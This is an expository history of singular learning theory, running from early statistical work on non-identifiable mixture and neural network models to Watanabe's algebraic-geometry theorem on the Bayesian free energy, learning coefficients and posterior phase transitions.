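# Singular learning theory: its origins, its long neglect in statistics and its revival in AI safety research

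## Models whose parameters cannot be identified, and what statistics did with them before 1998

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models where different parameter values can give the same predictions, such as neural networks. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed the theory from the late 1990s using tools from algebraic geometry. It had a small following for about twenty years. Mathematicians took it up around 2020 to study how training shapes neural networks, and AI alignment researchers soon did the same.

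Classical statistics assumes that enough data will single out one parameter value, and its best-known formulas depend on that assumption. Long before Watanabe's work, statisticians knew of models for which the assumption is false, and they had several ways of dealing with them.

### The basic quantities

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter w with d components. A network with a single neuron will serve as the example throughout. It takes a number x and returns

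y = a·tanh(bx) + noise,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1, and the noise follows the standard normal distribution. The parameter is w = (a, b), so d = 2. The weight b sets how steeply the neuron responds to its input, and a scales its output. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, begin their survey of singular models with this network, in a version that allows several inputs.

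Given n observed pairs of x and y, the likelihood of w is the probability density that the model with parameter w assigns to the observed outputs. The maximum likelihood estimate is the w with the highest likelihood. For the neuron, the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant minus half the sum of squared errors, so maximum likelihood is the same as least squares.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence K(w) measures how far the model at w is from the truth. It is the average, over the true distribution, of the log of the ratio of the true density to the model's density. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the true neuron has weights a₀ and b₀, then K(a, b) is half the average squared difference between a·tanh(bx) and a₀·tanh(b₀x). On average, the log-likelihood is n·K(w) lower at w than at the truth.

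Bayesian statistics adds a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that is chosen before seeing the data. The posterior, the distribution over the parameters after seeing the data, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the integral of that product. This integral is called the marginal likelihood, and it equals the likelihood averaged over the prior. Bayesians use it to compare models, usually by taking its negative logarithm, which is called the free energy. The lower a model's free energy, the more the data favour it.

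The Fisher information matrix I(w) is the d × d matrix whose (i, j) entry is the average product of the derivatives of the log density with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. If the true parameter is w₀, the divergence near w₀ is approximately the quadratic form ½(w − w₀)ᵀ I(w₀)(w − w₀). If this quadratic form is zero in some direction, a small step from w₀ in that direction leaves the predictions unchanged to first order.

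### Regular models and their penalties

A statistical model is regular if it is identifiable, meaning that different parameter values always give different distributions, and its Fisher information matrix is invertible at every parameter value. A model that fails either condition is singular.

The log-likelihood of a regular model, given some technical smoothness conditions, is shaped like an upside-down bowl near its maximum, and the quadratic approximation improves as the sample size n grows. The posterior then approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance I⁻¹/n, where I is the Fisher information matrix. No unbiased estimator can have a smaller covariance (the Cramér-Rao bound), and the maximum likelihood estimate attains this bound in the limit of large n.

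The Gaussian shape also makes the marginal likelihood easy to compute. Laplace's method replaces the integrand by its quadratic approximation and integrates that exactly, with the result

free energy ≈ −(maximum log-likelihood) + (d/2) log n + terms that stay bounded.

The middle term comes from the fraction of the prior occupied by parameters that fit the data well. The posterior has a width of order 1/√n in each of d directions, so this fraction is of order n^(−d/2), and minus its logarithm is (d/2) log n. Gideon Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC, 1978) keeps only the two leading terms.

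Hirotugu Akaike's criterion (AIC, 1974) aims at prediction on new data, and its penalty is d. Fitting d parameters raises the log-likelihood of the training data above its value at the true parameter by half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, which is d/2 on average. On fresh data of the same size the fitted parameter does worse than the true one by d/2 on average. The training score is therefore too high by d. (Textbooks often multiply both criteria by two.)

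Both penalties count parameters, and the count is only right if the bowl curves upwards from its lowest point in all d directions.

### One neuron with two possible truths

Suppose first that the true neuron has nonzero weights a₀ and b₀. The derivative of the output with respect to a is tanh(bx), and with respect to b it is a·x/cosh²(bx). As functions of x, these are not multiples of each other if the inputs vary in size, so the Fisher matrix is invertible at (a₀, b₀). Since tanh is an odd function, (−a₀, −b₀) gives the same outputs as (a₀, b₀), and the posterior has two peaks. Each peak approaches a Gaussian, and with a symmetric prior the second doubles the marginal likelihood. This lowers the free energy by log 2, about 0.69, regardless of n, so the BIC penalty, which is log n here, does not change.

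Now let the true function be zero, so that y is pure noise. The model fits perfectly if either a or b is zero, whatever the other parameter is. The set of true parameters is therefore the cross ab = 0, which Amari and colleagues call the critical set. On each arm of the cross, the Fisher matrix has a single nonzero entry, which is a² times the average of x² when b = 0 and the average of tanh²(bx) when a = 0. Where the arms meet, every entry is zero. The matrix has no inverse anywhere on the cross, so the Cramér-Rao bound has no meaning there.

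Near the crossing point, the divergence is approximately ½a²b² times the average of x². Its level curves are hyperbolas that run close to the lines a = 0 and b = 0, whereas in a regular model they would be ellipses around a point. If the inputs have average square 1 and n = 10,000, the data cannot rule out roughly the region where |ab| is below 0.01. In that region, b can be up to about 0.01 from zero when a = 1, and up to about 0.1 when a = 0.1. The region does not have the shape of a Gaussian at any sample size, so Laplace's method fails. Watanabe's theory replaces the d/2 in the regular formula with another number, the learning coefficient.

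The cross matters even though it has zero area in the plane of all (a, b) and a randomly chosen parameter would almost never lie exactly on it, because a true parameter near the cross already causes trouble. With a₀ = b₀ = 0.1 and the same inputs, the expected difference in log-likelihood between the true neuron and no neuron at all is about 0.00005 per example, or 0.5 after 10,000 examples, so the posterior still spreads over the whole cross. Amari and colleagues accept the classical theory only when the true parameter is sufficiently far from the singular points. People also use these criteria to decide whether a smaller network would do, which means asking whether the true parameter lies on the critical set of the larger one, and the formulas fail exactly when it does.

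### Harmless symmetry and real degeneracy

The sign flip and the cross are both failures of identifiability, but only the cross damages the theory. In a network that adds up H neurons of this kind, any neuron can have both its signs flipped and any two can trade places. A generic parameter therefore has 2^H·H! copies with the same predictions, or about 3.7 billion for H = 10. These copies are isolated points, each with its own well-curved bowl, and together they change the free energy by a constant (about 22 for H = 10) that does not grow with the amount of data. Fixing the signs and the order of the neurons would also leave only one copy.

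Degeneracy is the freedom to move a parameter continuously with little or no change in the predictions. If two neurons have the same input weight b, only the sum of their output weights matters, so the parameter can move along the line where that sum is constant. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weight can take any value. The degree of degeneracy varies across the parameter space. On the cross, the Fisher matrix has rank one along each arm and rank zero at the crossing. Ordering the neurons does not remove degeneracy.

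Fukumizu's *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* (1995) stated that the Fisher matrix of a network with one hidden layer has no inverse exactly when a hidden neuron has only zero input weights, a hidden neuron has only zero output weights, or two hidden neurons have the same input weights and bias up to a common sign. In each case a smaller network computes the same function, so the matrix has no inverse exactly when the network has a redundant hidden neuron.

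Gaussian mixtures, like networks, can have parameters that cannot be identified. A Gaussian mixture describes a population made up of several groups, each with its own bell curve. *Testing the Order of a Model Using Locally Conic Parametrization* (Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat, 1999) points out that treating all permutations of the groups as equivalent removes the ambiguity in how they are labelled, but that a single bell curve can still be written in infinitely many ways as a mixture of identical curves, with any weights that add up to one. The paper finds the same problem in ARMA models, a standard family of time series models in which the spectrum involves a ratio of two polynomials. If both polynomials have a higher degree than the data require, they can be multiplied by a common factor without changing the ratio.

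### Mixtures and the likelihood ratio

Statisticians first met the problem in mixture models. Amari and colleagues trace the observation that likelihoods behave strangely in these models to work by Harold Hotelling and Hermann Weyl in 1939. The practical question is whether a population consists of one group or two. In the simplest version, each observation comes from a standard normal distribution with probability 1 − π, and from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1 with probability π. There is only one group when πμ = 0, which gives the same cross as in the neuron example, except that π cannot be negative.

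The standard tool is the likelihood ratio test, which rejects the smaller model if twice the difference in log-likelihood between the best fits of the two models is too large. In regular models, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution when the smaller model is true, with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra parameters, and this distribution sets the threshold for rejection. In 1985 the statistician John Hartigan proved that for this mixture, with no bound on μ, the statistic tends to infinity as the sample grows even when there is only one group, so a test with any fixed threshold will eventually detect a second group that does not exist.

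Fukumizu explains and generalises the argument in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*. If μ is fixed and only π varies, the model has one parameter, and the best gain in log-likelihood is about half the square of a standard normal variable U(μ) when U(μ) is positive, and about zero otherwise. Fitting the full model also involves maximising over μ. The correlation between U(μ) and U(ν) is close to exp(−(μ − ν)²/2) when both means are large, so well-separated means give nearly independent variables. The maximum of m independent standard normal variables is about √(2 log m), which grows without limit as m does. Searching over μ therefore creates many separate opportunities for random variation in the data to look like a second group.

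Hartigan conjectured that the statistic grows on the order of log log n, and Fukumizu credits the proof to Bickel and Chernoff in 1993 and to later work by Liu and Shao. This growth is very slow, since log log n is about 1.9 for a thousand observations and 2.6 for a million. Someone running simulations could easily conclude that the statistic levels off, but the chi-squared table is still wrong at every sample size.

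Statisticians usually responded by constraining the parameters. Ghosh and Sen, also in 1985, derived a limiting distribution on the assumption that the two groups lie a minimum distance apart. For the neuron, this would amount to forbidding small values of b, which removes one arm of the cross and the crossing point. Others confined μ to a bounded interval. Chen and Li (2008) write that the divergence forces most researchers to do so. They also cite Hall and Stewart's result that, if μ is left unrestricted, the test detects a second group only at distances of order √(log log n / n) from the one-group model, instead of the usual 1/√n.

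Constraining μ stops the likelihood ratio statistic from diverging, but the statistic still doesn't follow a chi-squared distribution, so a test needs its actual distribution. In the early 1990s, Böhning, Dietz and colleagues looked for this distribution by simulation in *The Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Mixtures of Densities*. They found that it differed between families of distributions, so a threshold for normal mixtures can't be used for Poisson mixtures.

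Didier Dacunha-Castelle and Élisabeth Gassiat gave the most general treatment of the decade in *Testing in Locally Conic Models, and Application to Mixture Models*, a 1995 preprint published in 1997. The preprint traces the problem to the estimators. As π or μ approaches zero, the Fisher information about the other parameter vanishes and the variance of its estimate is unbounded, so the joint estimates do not converge. The published version calls Ghosh and Sen's separation condition "highly unsatisfactory" and does without it. It describes each distribution near the truth by two new parameters, a distance from the truth and a direction of approach, with the distance scaled so that the Fisher information along every direction equals one. Only the direction is then non-identifiable, and the distance can be estimated from data. The set of distributions near the truth looks like a cone with the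 truth at its tip, hence the name "locally conic".

To apply the method to the neuron, suppose the true function is zero. The direction is the curve tanh(bx) divided by its root-mean-square size, and the distance is |a| times that size. For each fixed b, the best choice of a improves the log-likelihood by about ½Z(b)², where Z(b) is a standard normal variable that measures how well the noise matches the curve. The likelihood ratio statistic is therefore approximately the maximum of Z(b)² over all b. As b shrinks to zero, the scaled curve approaches a straight line, and as b grows, it approaches a step at zero. For normally distributed inputs, these two limits have a correlation of about 0.8, so the maximum is taken over a narrow range of directions. The statistic has a finite limiting distribution, but it is not the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom that AIC relies on.

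In the general theorem, the limit is likewise the supremum of the squares of a family of correlated normal variables, one for each direction, with negative values set to zero where the geometry allows approach from one side only. The theorem requires a set of directions that is not too rich, so for normal mixtures the means must again be bounded. Under that condition it solves the testing problem, but it is awkward to use because for mixtures the limiting distribution depends on the unknown true distribution, and formulas for such suprema are hard to obtain. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat suggest estimating the threshold by bootstrap, that is, by simulating from a fitted model. From 2001, other statisticians instead added to the log-likelihood a penalty term that tends to minus infinity as the parameters approach degenerate values. They recovered combinations of chi-squared distributions, which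 can be tabulated.

### Neural networks

Neural network researchers met the same obstacle in the engineering problem of choosing how many hidden neurons a network should have. In 1993 Hagiwara, Toda and Usui tried using AIC to choose the number and found that it worked badly. According to Amari and colleagues, these three were the first in the field to notice the problem, and they attributed it to the singular structure of the networks.

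Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, extended AIC to cases where no network in the family matches the truth and to training with other loss functions and regularisation terms. Their penalty replaces the number of parameters with a measure of complexity that equals that number in the ordinary case. But the derivation still relies on the classical expansion around a single best parameter. Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues (2001) recall, in *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network regression*, that this technique is not available when the target function belongs to the assumed family of networks. The criterion therefore improves on AIC for misspecified models but does not solve the problem of redundant neurons.

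Fukumizu prevented the degeneracy by deleting redundant neurons during training. His 1995 paper concerns active learning, in which the learner chooses its own training inputs, and his method for choosing them requires the inverse of the Fisher matrix. In the one-neuron example, his rule would remove the neuron when a² times the average of tanh²(bx) falls below A/n, for some small constant A. Similar rules merge two neurons that have become nearly identical, or fold a nearly constant one into the bias. He tested the method on a network with three hidden neurons and a target that needed only one, in 30 runs with up to 1,000 training points. Active learning with deletion gave lower average errors than ordinary training on random inputs. It also did so in a harder test with seven hidden neurons and a target outside the family. Deletion keeps the classical formulas usable, but the user must choose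 a cut-off, and the method does not describe what happens in a network that keeps its redundant neurons.

The likelihood ratio paper answers that question for networks whose neurons also have bias terms. A bias lets a neuron place its step anywhere along the input axis, and this alone makes the statistic diverge when the network has even one redundant neuron. Two redundant neurons can form a narrow bump, stepping up at one point and down again shortly after. Bumps on separate intervals match separate stretches of noise, and the number of usable intervals grows like a power of n. Fukumizu deduces that, with a probability that does not vanish, the spurious gain in log-likelihood is at least of order log n. AIC's penalty does not grow with n, so it cannot offset such a gain. BIC's penalty grows at the same rate as this lower bound, so the outcome depends on constants that the classical theory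 does not supply. These results came after 1998. Fukumizu (1999) still wrote, in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases*, that little was known about maximum likelihood in networks larger than their target requires.

Shun-ichi Amari, of the RIKEN Brain Science Institute, studied the geometry of training. Near the crossing point of the one-neuron model, the output hardly responds to either weight, so gradient descent takes tiny steps. In larger networks, two neurons can drift together, behave as one for a long time and then separate. The error stays on a plateau while they behave as one, even if the true parameter is regular and far away. Amari's natural gradient (1998) multiplies each step by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. This inverse does not exist on the critical set but becomes very large near it, which drives the parameter away. Amari and colleagues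 report simulations of three small models in which the plateaus of ordinary gradient descent disappear. The method speeds up training but does not provide a criterion for choosing between models.

Almost all of this work concerns how to find a single best-fitting parameter, how it fluctuates and how to test with it. The posterior, by contrast, averages over the whole critical set. Amari and colleagues remark that a smooth prior on the parameters strongly favours some functions over others. In the one-neuron model, every point on the cross represents the zero function, so that function receives infinitely more prior density than any other. They think this is why Bayesian methods tend to avoid overfitting in large networks, but add that no theory explained how to choose the prior.

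They name Watanabe as the first to study how singularities affect Bayesian inference. He was close to this circle. He had written with Fukumizu on the choice of training data in 1994, and in fiscal year 2000 Watanabe, Fukumizu, Amari and Hagiwara were among the six members of a joint project at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics in Tokyo (Fukumizu, 2000, *ニューラルネットワークと非正則モデルの推定理論*, "Estimation theory for neural networks and non-regular models").

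## Watanabe's theorem on the marginal likelihood, 1998 to 2001

The posterior averages over every parameter that fits the data, so its behaviour in a singular model depends on how much of the parameter space fits nearly as well as the best parameter. Watanabe found a way to measure that amount and used it to derive the large-sample form of the free energy, with the learning coefficient in place of d/2.

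### What the theorem states

Let L(w) be the population loss, which is the expected value of −log p(x|w) when x comes from the true distribution. Let Lₙ(w) be the average of the same quantity over the n observations, and let w₀ be a parameter with the lowest population loss. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the theorem in this form:

free energy = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded.

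The learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty.

One of the theorem's four conditions is that the log density must be an analytic function of the parameter, meaning that near each parameter value it equals its Taylor series. The tanh neuron satisfies this when its inputs are bounded. The condition can fail at the kinks in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. The 2022 review relaxes the condition slightly, requiring only that the excess loss L(w) − L(w₀) be an analytic function times a positive one.

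The parameter set must also be compact (closed and bounded). This excludes Hartigan's mixture, in which an unbounded mean μ makes the likelihood ratio diverge. The prior must be smooth, and it must also be positive at some best parameter for λ to be at most d/2.

The last condition originally required some parameter of the model to reproduce the true distribution exactly. The later version requires only "relatively finite variance", which means that the average of f² is at most a constant times the average of f, where f(x, w) is the log of the ratio of the density at w₀ to the density at w. This holds whenever the model contains the true distribution, and also whenever there is a single best parameter and the loss curves upwards in all directions around it. It can fail when the model is singular and does not contain the true distribution.

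One example of failure is a model made up of two-dimensional normal distributions with identity covariance and means on the unit circle, when the true mean is the centre of the circle. Every point on the circle has the same population loss, so the average of f is zero everywhere. The average of f² is not, because the distributions differ. The log-likelihoods of two points on the circle then differ by a random amount of order √n, which is far larger than log n, so the free energy takes a different form.

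### The volume of nearly optimal parameters

The excess loss of w over the best parameter w₀ is K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀). If the model contains the truth, K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model. Apart from random fluctuations, the likelihood of w is exp(−nK(w)) times the likelihood of w₀. This factor is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above 1/n. The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the likelihood of w₀ times V(1/n), where V(ε) is the prior probability that K(w) is below ε.

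In a regular model, the parameters with K below ε fill an ellipsoid whose width is of order √ε in each of d directions, so V(ε) is of order ε^(d/2). In general, Watanabe shows that V(ε) is approximately a constant times

ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Setting ε = 1/n and taking the negative logarithm of the volume gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, which is the penalty in the theorem. Watanabe therefore describes λ as a generalised dimension. Doubling the sample size divides the volume of acceptable parameters by about 2^λ. For a regular model with d parameters, the factor is 2^(d/2), so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

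The one-neuron model a·tanh(bx) shows how this works when the true function is zero. Near the crossing point K is proportional to a²b², and constant factors do not affect λ or m. Let K be exactly a²b², and let the prior be uniform on the square where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Then K is below ε when ab is below √ε. For a below √ε, every b in the square qualifies, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger a, the weight b can go up to √ε/a, which contributes √ε · ½ log(1/ε). The total is

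V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.001 the region covers about 14% of the square. If K were a² + b², as in a regular model, it would cover 0.08%.

The value 1/2 comes from the arms of the cross. Near a point on one arm away from the crossing, K rises in only one direction, so V(ε) is the area of a thin strip of width about √ε. The strip widens towards the crossing, which adds the logarithmic factor and raises m from 1 to 2.

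At n = 1,000, the BIC penalty for this two-parameter model is log 1,000 = 6.91. The singular penalty is 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.52, up to a constant. If instead the true neuron has nonzero weights, the model is regular near the truth, λ is 1 and the singular penalty is also 6.91. The singular penalty is therefore lower when the truth is simpler, while the BIC penalty is the same in both cases. This dependence on the truth is also a practical drawback, because the statistician does not know the true distribution.

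The coefficient λ never exceeds d/2 when the prior is positive at a best parameter. K is never negative and equals zero at that parameter, so near it K lies below some quadratic function, and the set where K is below ε contains an ellipsoid with volume of order ε^(d/2). Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, adds that λ is strictly below d/2 if the matrix of second derivatives of the loss has determinant zero at such a point. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the formula as a far-reaching generalisation of Laplace's method, since both obtain the marginal likelihood from how the loss grows near its minima.

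### The proof

The volume argument assumes that V(ε) has a definite power law and that random fluctuations do not invalidate the result. Watanabe proved both. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, his seven-page paper for the 1999 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), outlines the proof. There the free energy is an average over all possible training sets, with the log-likelihood of the true distribution already subtracted.

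The first step removes the randomness. Let Kₙ(w) be the excess loss measured on the sample, so that its expected value is K(w). The quantity of interest is the average of −log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior. Define

F*(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

in which no random quantity remains. Jensen's inequality, which compares the logarithm of an average with the average of a logarithm, shows that the average free energy is at most F*(n).

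To bound the free energy from below, let A be the largest value of √n·|Kₙ(w) − K(w)| / √K(w) over all w. Then nKₙ(w) is at least nK(w) − A√(nK(w)), which is at least ½(nK(w) − A²). Watanabe proves that the average of A² stays bounded as n grows, so the average free energy is at least F*(n/2) minus a constant. Halving n changes λ log n only by the constant λ log 2, so if F* has the form that the theorem claims, the free energy has it too.

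The condition on the truth matters here because the definition of A divides by √K. Since √K vanishes at the best parameters, the fluctuations have to vanish there at least as fast.

The second step turns the integral over d parameters into an integral over one variable. Let v(t) be the density of K under the prior, so that v(t)dt is the prior probability that K lies between t and t + dt. Then

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt.

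For large n, only the behaviour of v near t = 0 matters. To find it, Watanabe uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ∫ t^z v(t) dt,

which he attributes to the Soviet mathematician Israel Gel'fand. The integral converges when z has a positive real part. As z moves below zero, K(w)^z grows without limit near the best parameters, and the integral diverges sooner the more prior volume lies near them. The point of first divergence is z = −λ. If v(t) behaves like t^(λ−1) near zero, then ζ contains the integral of t^(z+λ−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1/(z + λ). An extra factor of (log 1/t)^(m−1) turns this into a constant times 1/(z + λ)^m. Conversely, if the largest pole of ζ is −λ and has order m, then v(t) behaves like t^(λ−1)(log 1/t)^(m−1) near zero.

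Reading v from the poles requires extending ζ beyond the region where the integral converges. In the 1999 paper Watanabe does this with the b-function, also known as the Bernstein-Sato polynomial. For any analytic K there is a differential operator D and a polynomial b(z) such that

D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z.

If K = w², for instance, then b(z) = (z + 1)(z + ½), because a quarter of the second derivative of w^(2z+2) is (z + 1)(z + ½)w^(2z). Substituting this relation into the zeta function and integrating by parts gives ζ(z) as an integral involving K^(z+1), divided by b(z). The new integral converges for z down to −1, and repeating the step extends ζ to the whole complex plane. Poles can appear only at the roots of b and at whole-number distances below them, all of which are negative rational numbers.

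The third step finds the largest pole. If K is a monomial, such as a²b², the integral splits into a product of one-variable integrals that anyone can do. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that every analytic K can be brought to this form by a change of variables w = g(u). In each of finitely many coordinate patches,

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d),

and the prior times the volume factor of the change of variables is a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) · … · u_d^(h_d)|. The integral over uⱼ of uⱼ^(2kⱼz + hⱼ) has a pole at z = −(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). Therefore λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all variables and patches, and m is the largest number of variables in one patch that attain it.

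The one-neuron example needs no change of variables. With K = a²b² on the unit square, ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)². Its only pole is at z = −1/2 and has order 2, which agrees with the volume calculation.

A regular model does need a resolution, because K = w₁² + w₂² is a sum. The substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²), with volume factor |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is always positive, so it does not affect λ, which is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the expected d/2. This substitution, called a blow-up, sends the whole line u₁ = 0 to the single point w = 0, so that each direction of approach to that point gets its own point on the line. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that finitely many blow-ups are enough for any singularity. Different resolutions all give the same λ and m.

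The last step returns to the marginal likelihood. Substituting v(t) ≈ t^(λ−1)(log 1/t)^(m−1) into the integral of exp(−nt)v(t) and writing t = s/n gives a constant times n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this expression is the penalty in the theorem.

For the one-neuron example, the density is v(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t). The integral is very nearly (√π/4)(log n + 1.96)/√n, and its negative logarithm is 2.08 at n = 1,000. The formula gives 1.52, and adding the constant log(4/√π), or 0.81, brings it to 2.33. The discrepancy of 0.25 comes from the 1.96 added to log n, and it falls only to 0.13 at a million observations. An expansion in log log n can therefore be accurate in the limit but noticeably off at realistic sample sizes.

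All the mathematical tools had existed since the 1970s. Michael Atiyah applied Hironaka's theorem to integrals of this kind in 1970, and Masaki Kashiwara's paper on b-functions appeared in 1976. Watanabe saw that the marginal likelihood of a singular model is such an integral, and showed that the noise in the data does not change its leading terms.

This treatment gives the average free energy. To describe the free energy of a single data set, Watanabe later used the resolved coordinates for the noise as well. In the original parameters, the fluctuation divided by √K takes the form 0/0 at the best parameters. The fluctuation contains the same monomial as √K when written in the coordinates u, so the monomial cancels and the ratio is well defined everywhere. The ratio converges to a Gaussian process that determines the bounded random term.

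### Calculating λ for larger models

The NIPS paper works one example in full, a network with two hidden neurons

y = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x) + noise,

with a true function of zero. The true parameters are those with a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 and a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ = 0, and near the origin K behaves like the sum of the squares of these two expressions. With four new variables, the substitution is

a₁ = u₁, b₂ = u₂, a₂ = u₁u₃u₄, b₁ = u₂u₄(u₂² − u₃).

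The first expression becomes u₁u₂³u₄, and the second is a multiple of it. K is therefore u₁²u₂⁶u₄² times a positive function, and the volume factor is |u₁u₂³u₄|. The candidates for λ are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for u₁ and u₄, and (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3 for u₂. The smallest is 2/3, and only u₂ attains it, so λ = 2/3 and m = 1. At n = 1,000, the BIC penalty for the four parameters would be 2 log n, or 13.8, while the singular penalty is (2/3) log n, or 4.6.

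If the two neurons fed separate outputs, K would be a sum of two terms with no parameters in common, and their learning coefficients would add to give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The actual value is lower, at 2/3, because the neurons share an output and can cancel each other.

Finding such a substitution takes ingenuity, and Watanabe notes in his next NIPS paper that a complete resolution is in general not easy to find. An incomplete one still helps, because any pole it reveals gives an upper bound on λ. In that paper, Watanabe (2000), in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, bounds λ in this way for a network with M inputs, N outputs and H hidden neurons with biases, when the true function needs only H₀ of them:

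λ ≤ ½ [H₀(M + N + 1) + (H − H₀)·min(M + 1, N)].

Each necessary neuron adds half its number of parameters to the upper bound on λ, as in a regular model, and each redundant neuron adds less. A network with one input, one output and ten hidden neurons has 30 parameters, so BIC uses a coefficient of 15. If representing the true function takes two neurons, λ is at most 7.

Other researchers later turned the calculation of λ into a problem for computer algebra. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) reformulates λ as a property of a set of polynomials and develops methods for computing it, but notes that mathematicians had not studied such quantities much over the real numbers, as statistics requires. Exact values are now known for several families, including normal mixtures, matrix factorisation and deep linear networks. Kurumadani reports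 in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) that there was still no method for singular models in general. He derives upper bounds from points where the set of true parameters is smooth, which avoids resolving the worst singularities.

### A prior that removes the advantage

The low penalty depends on the prior as well as the model. Jeffreys' prior is a standard choice for statisticians who want results that do not depend on how they parametrise the model. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, so it is zero wherever that matrix has no inverse. Watanabe (2000) proves that with this prior λ is at least d/2 when the model contains the truth, and that for the networks above λ equals d/2, with m = 1.

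The one-neuron example shows why. Near the crossing, the square root of the determinant is proportional to |a|·|b|³. The zeta function is then proportional to 1/((2z + 2)(2z + 4)), whose largest pole is −1. So λ = 1, and the penalty returns to the BIC value of 6.91 at n = 1,000. The prior places so little weight near the cross that the large volume there no longer lowers the penalty.

Watanabe concluded that a positive prior is better for prediction, but that Jeffreys' prior may be better for finding the true number of neurons, because a positive prior lets a network with redundant neurons keep a low free energy.

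### Competition between regions

The same formula applies to parts of the parameter space. Divide the space into finitely many regions, and let region k have lowest loss L_k and a learning coefficient λ_k computed from the excess loss over L_k within that region. The marginal likelihood is the sum of the contributions of the regions, and each region's share of the sum is its posterior probability. Up to smaller terms, the free energy of region k is

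n·L_k + λ_k log n,

and the free energy of the whole model is the minimum of these values. Watanabe's 2024 review gives the derivation, which needs only the fact that a sum of K positive numbers lies between its largest term and K times that term.

The loss term grows in proportion to n, and the penalty grows only like log n. With little data, most of the posterior probability can therefore lie in a region with a higher loss and a small λ, and with more data it moves to a region with a lower loss and a larger λ. Setting the two free energies equal gives

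n / log n = (gap in λ) / (gap in loss).

If the second region's loss is 0.01 lower and its λ is 2 higher, the right-hand side is 200 and the crossing is near n = 1,460. At n = 1,000 the formula gives odds of about 45 to 1 in favor of the first region, and at n = 2,000 about 120 to 1 in favor of the second. This change is called a phase transition of the posterior. It does not occur in a regular model, where the posterior narrows steadily around one point.

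The 2000 paper contains an early form of this idea. Watanabe considers a network with H hidden neurons that cannot represent the true function exactly. For each k up to H, he takes the best approximation using only k neurons, with error E(k) and with λ(k) given by the bound above for k necessary neurons. He proves that the free energy, after subtracting the truth's own contribution, is at most the minimum over k of n·E(k)/σ² + λ(k) log n, plus a constant, where σ² is the noise variance. The minimizing k grows with n. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the posterior jumps, but it already contains the trade-off between fit and λ.

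Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the prediction on a small ReLU network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in the important solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The pentagon's λ is lower because its sixth input is unused, which leaves three parameters free. Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon at n = 601. When they sampled from the posterior for ten data sets at each of a range of sample sizes, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700.

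The agreement is good, but it depends partly on the bounded term. The prior is a normal distribution centred at zero, so its density is lower at the hexagon, which has larger weights than the pentagon. Chen and colleagues estimated that this adds 2.75 to the free energy gap. Without that correction, the crossing predicted by the same equation is near n = 445. They acknowledge that the constant terms are poorly understood and that the free energy formula, which holds for large n, may be unreliable at small n. Their classification of the samples also becomes uncertain below about 400 observations. The network's loss is not analytic at one family of solutions, the squares, but the comparison of pentagon and hexagon does not involve them.

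If the constants are small enough to ignore, the equation for the crossing has two consequences. A region with both a lower loss and a lower λ than another has the larger posterior probability at every sample size, so a phase transition always goes towards a higher λ. In a series of transitions, each one lowers the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before.

These results describe the posterior as the number of observations grows, not how a network changes while gradient descent trains it on a fixed data set. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still lists the connection between the two as a central open question.

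### How Watanabe published the result

The work appeared in short papers over about three years, beginning with a 1998 article on the generalisation error of layered models in the Japanese edition of the *IEICE Transactions*, an engineering journal. An English translation followed in 2000. In the 1999 NIPS paper, the polynomial that replaces K in the two-neuron example comes from the 1998 article.

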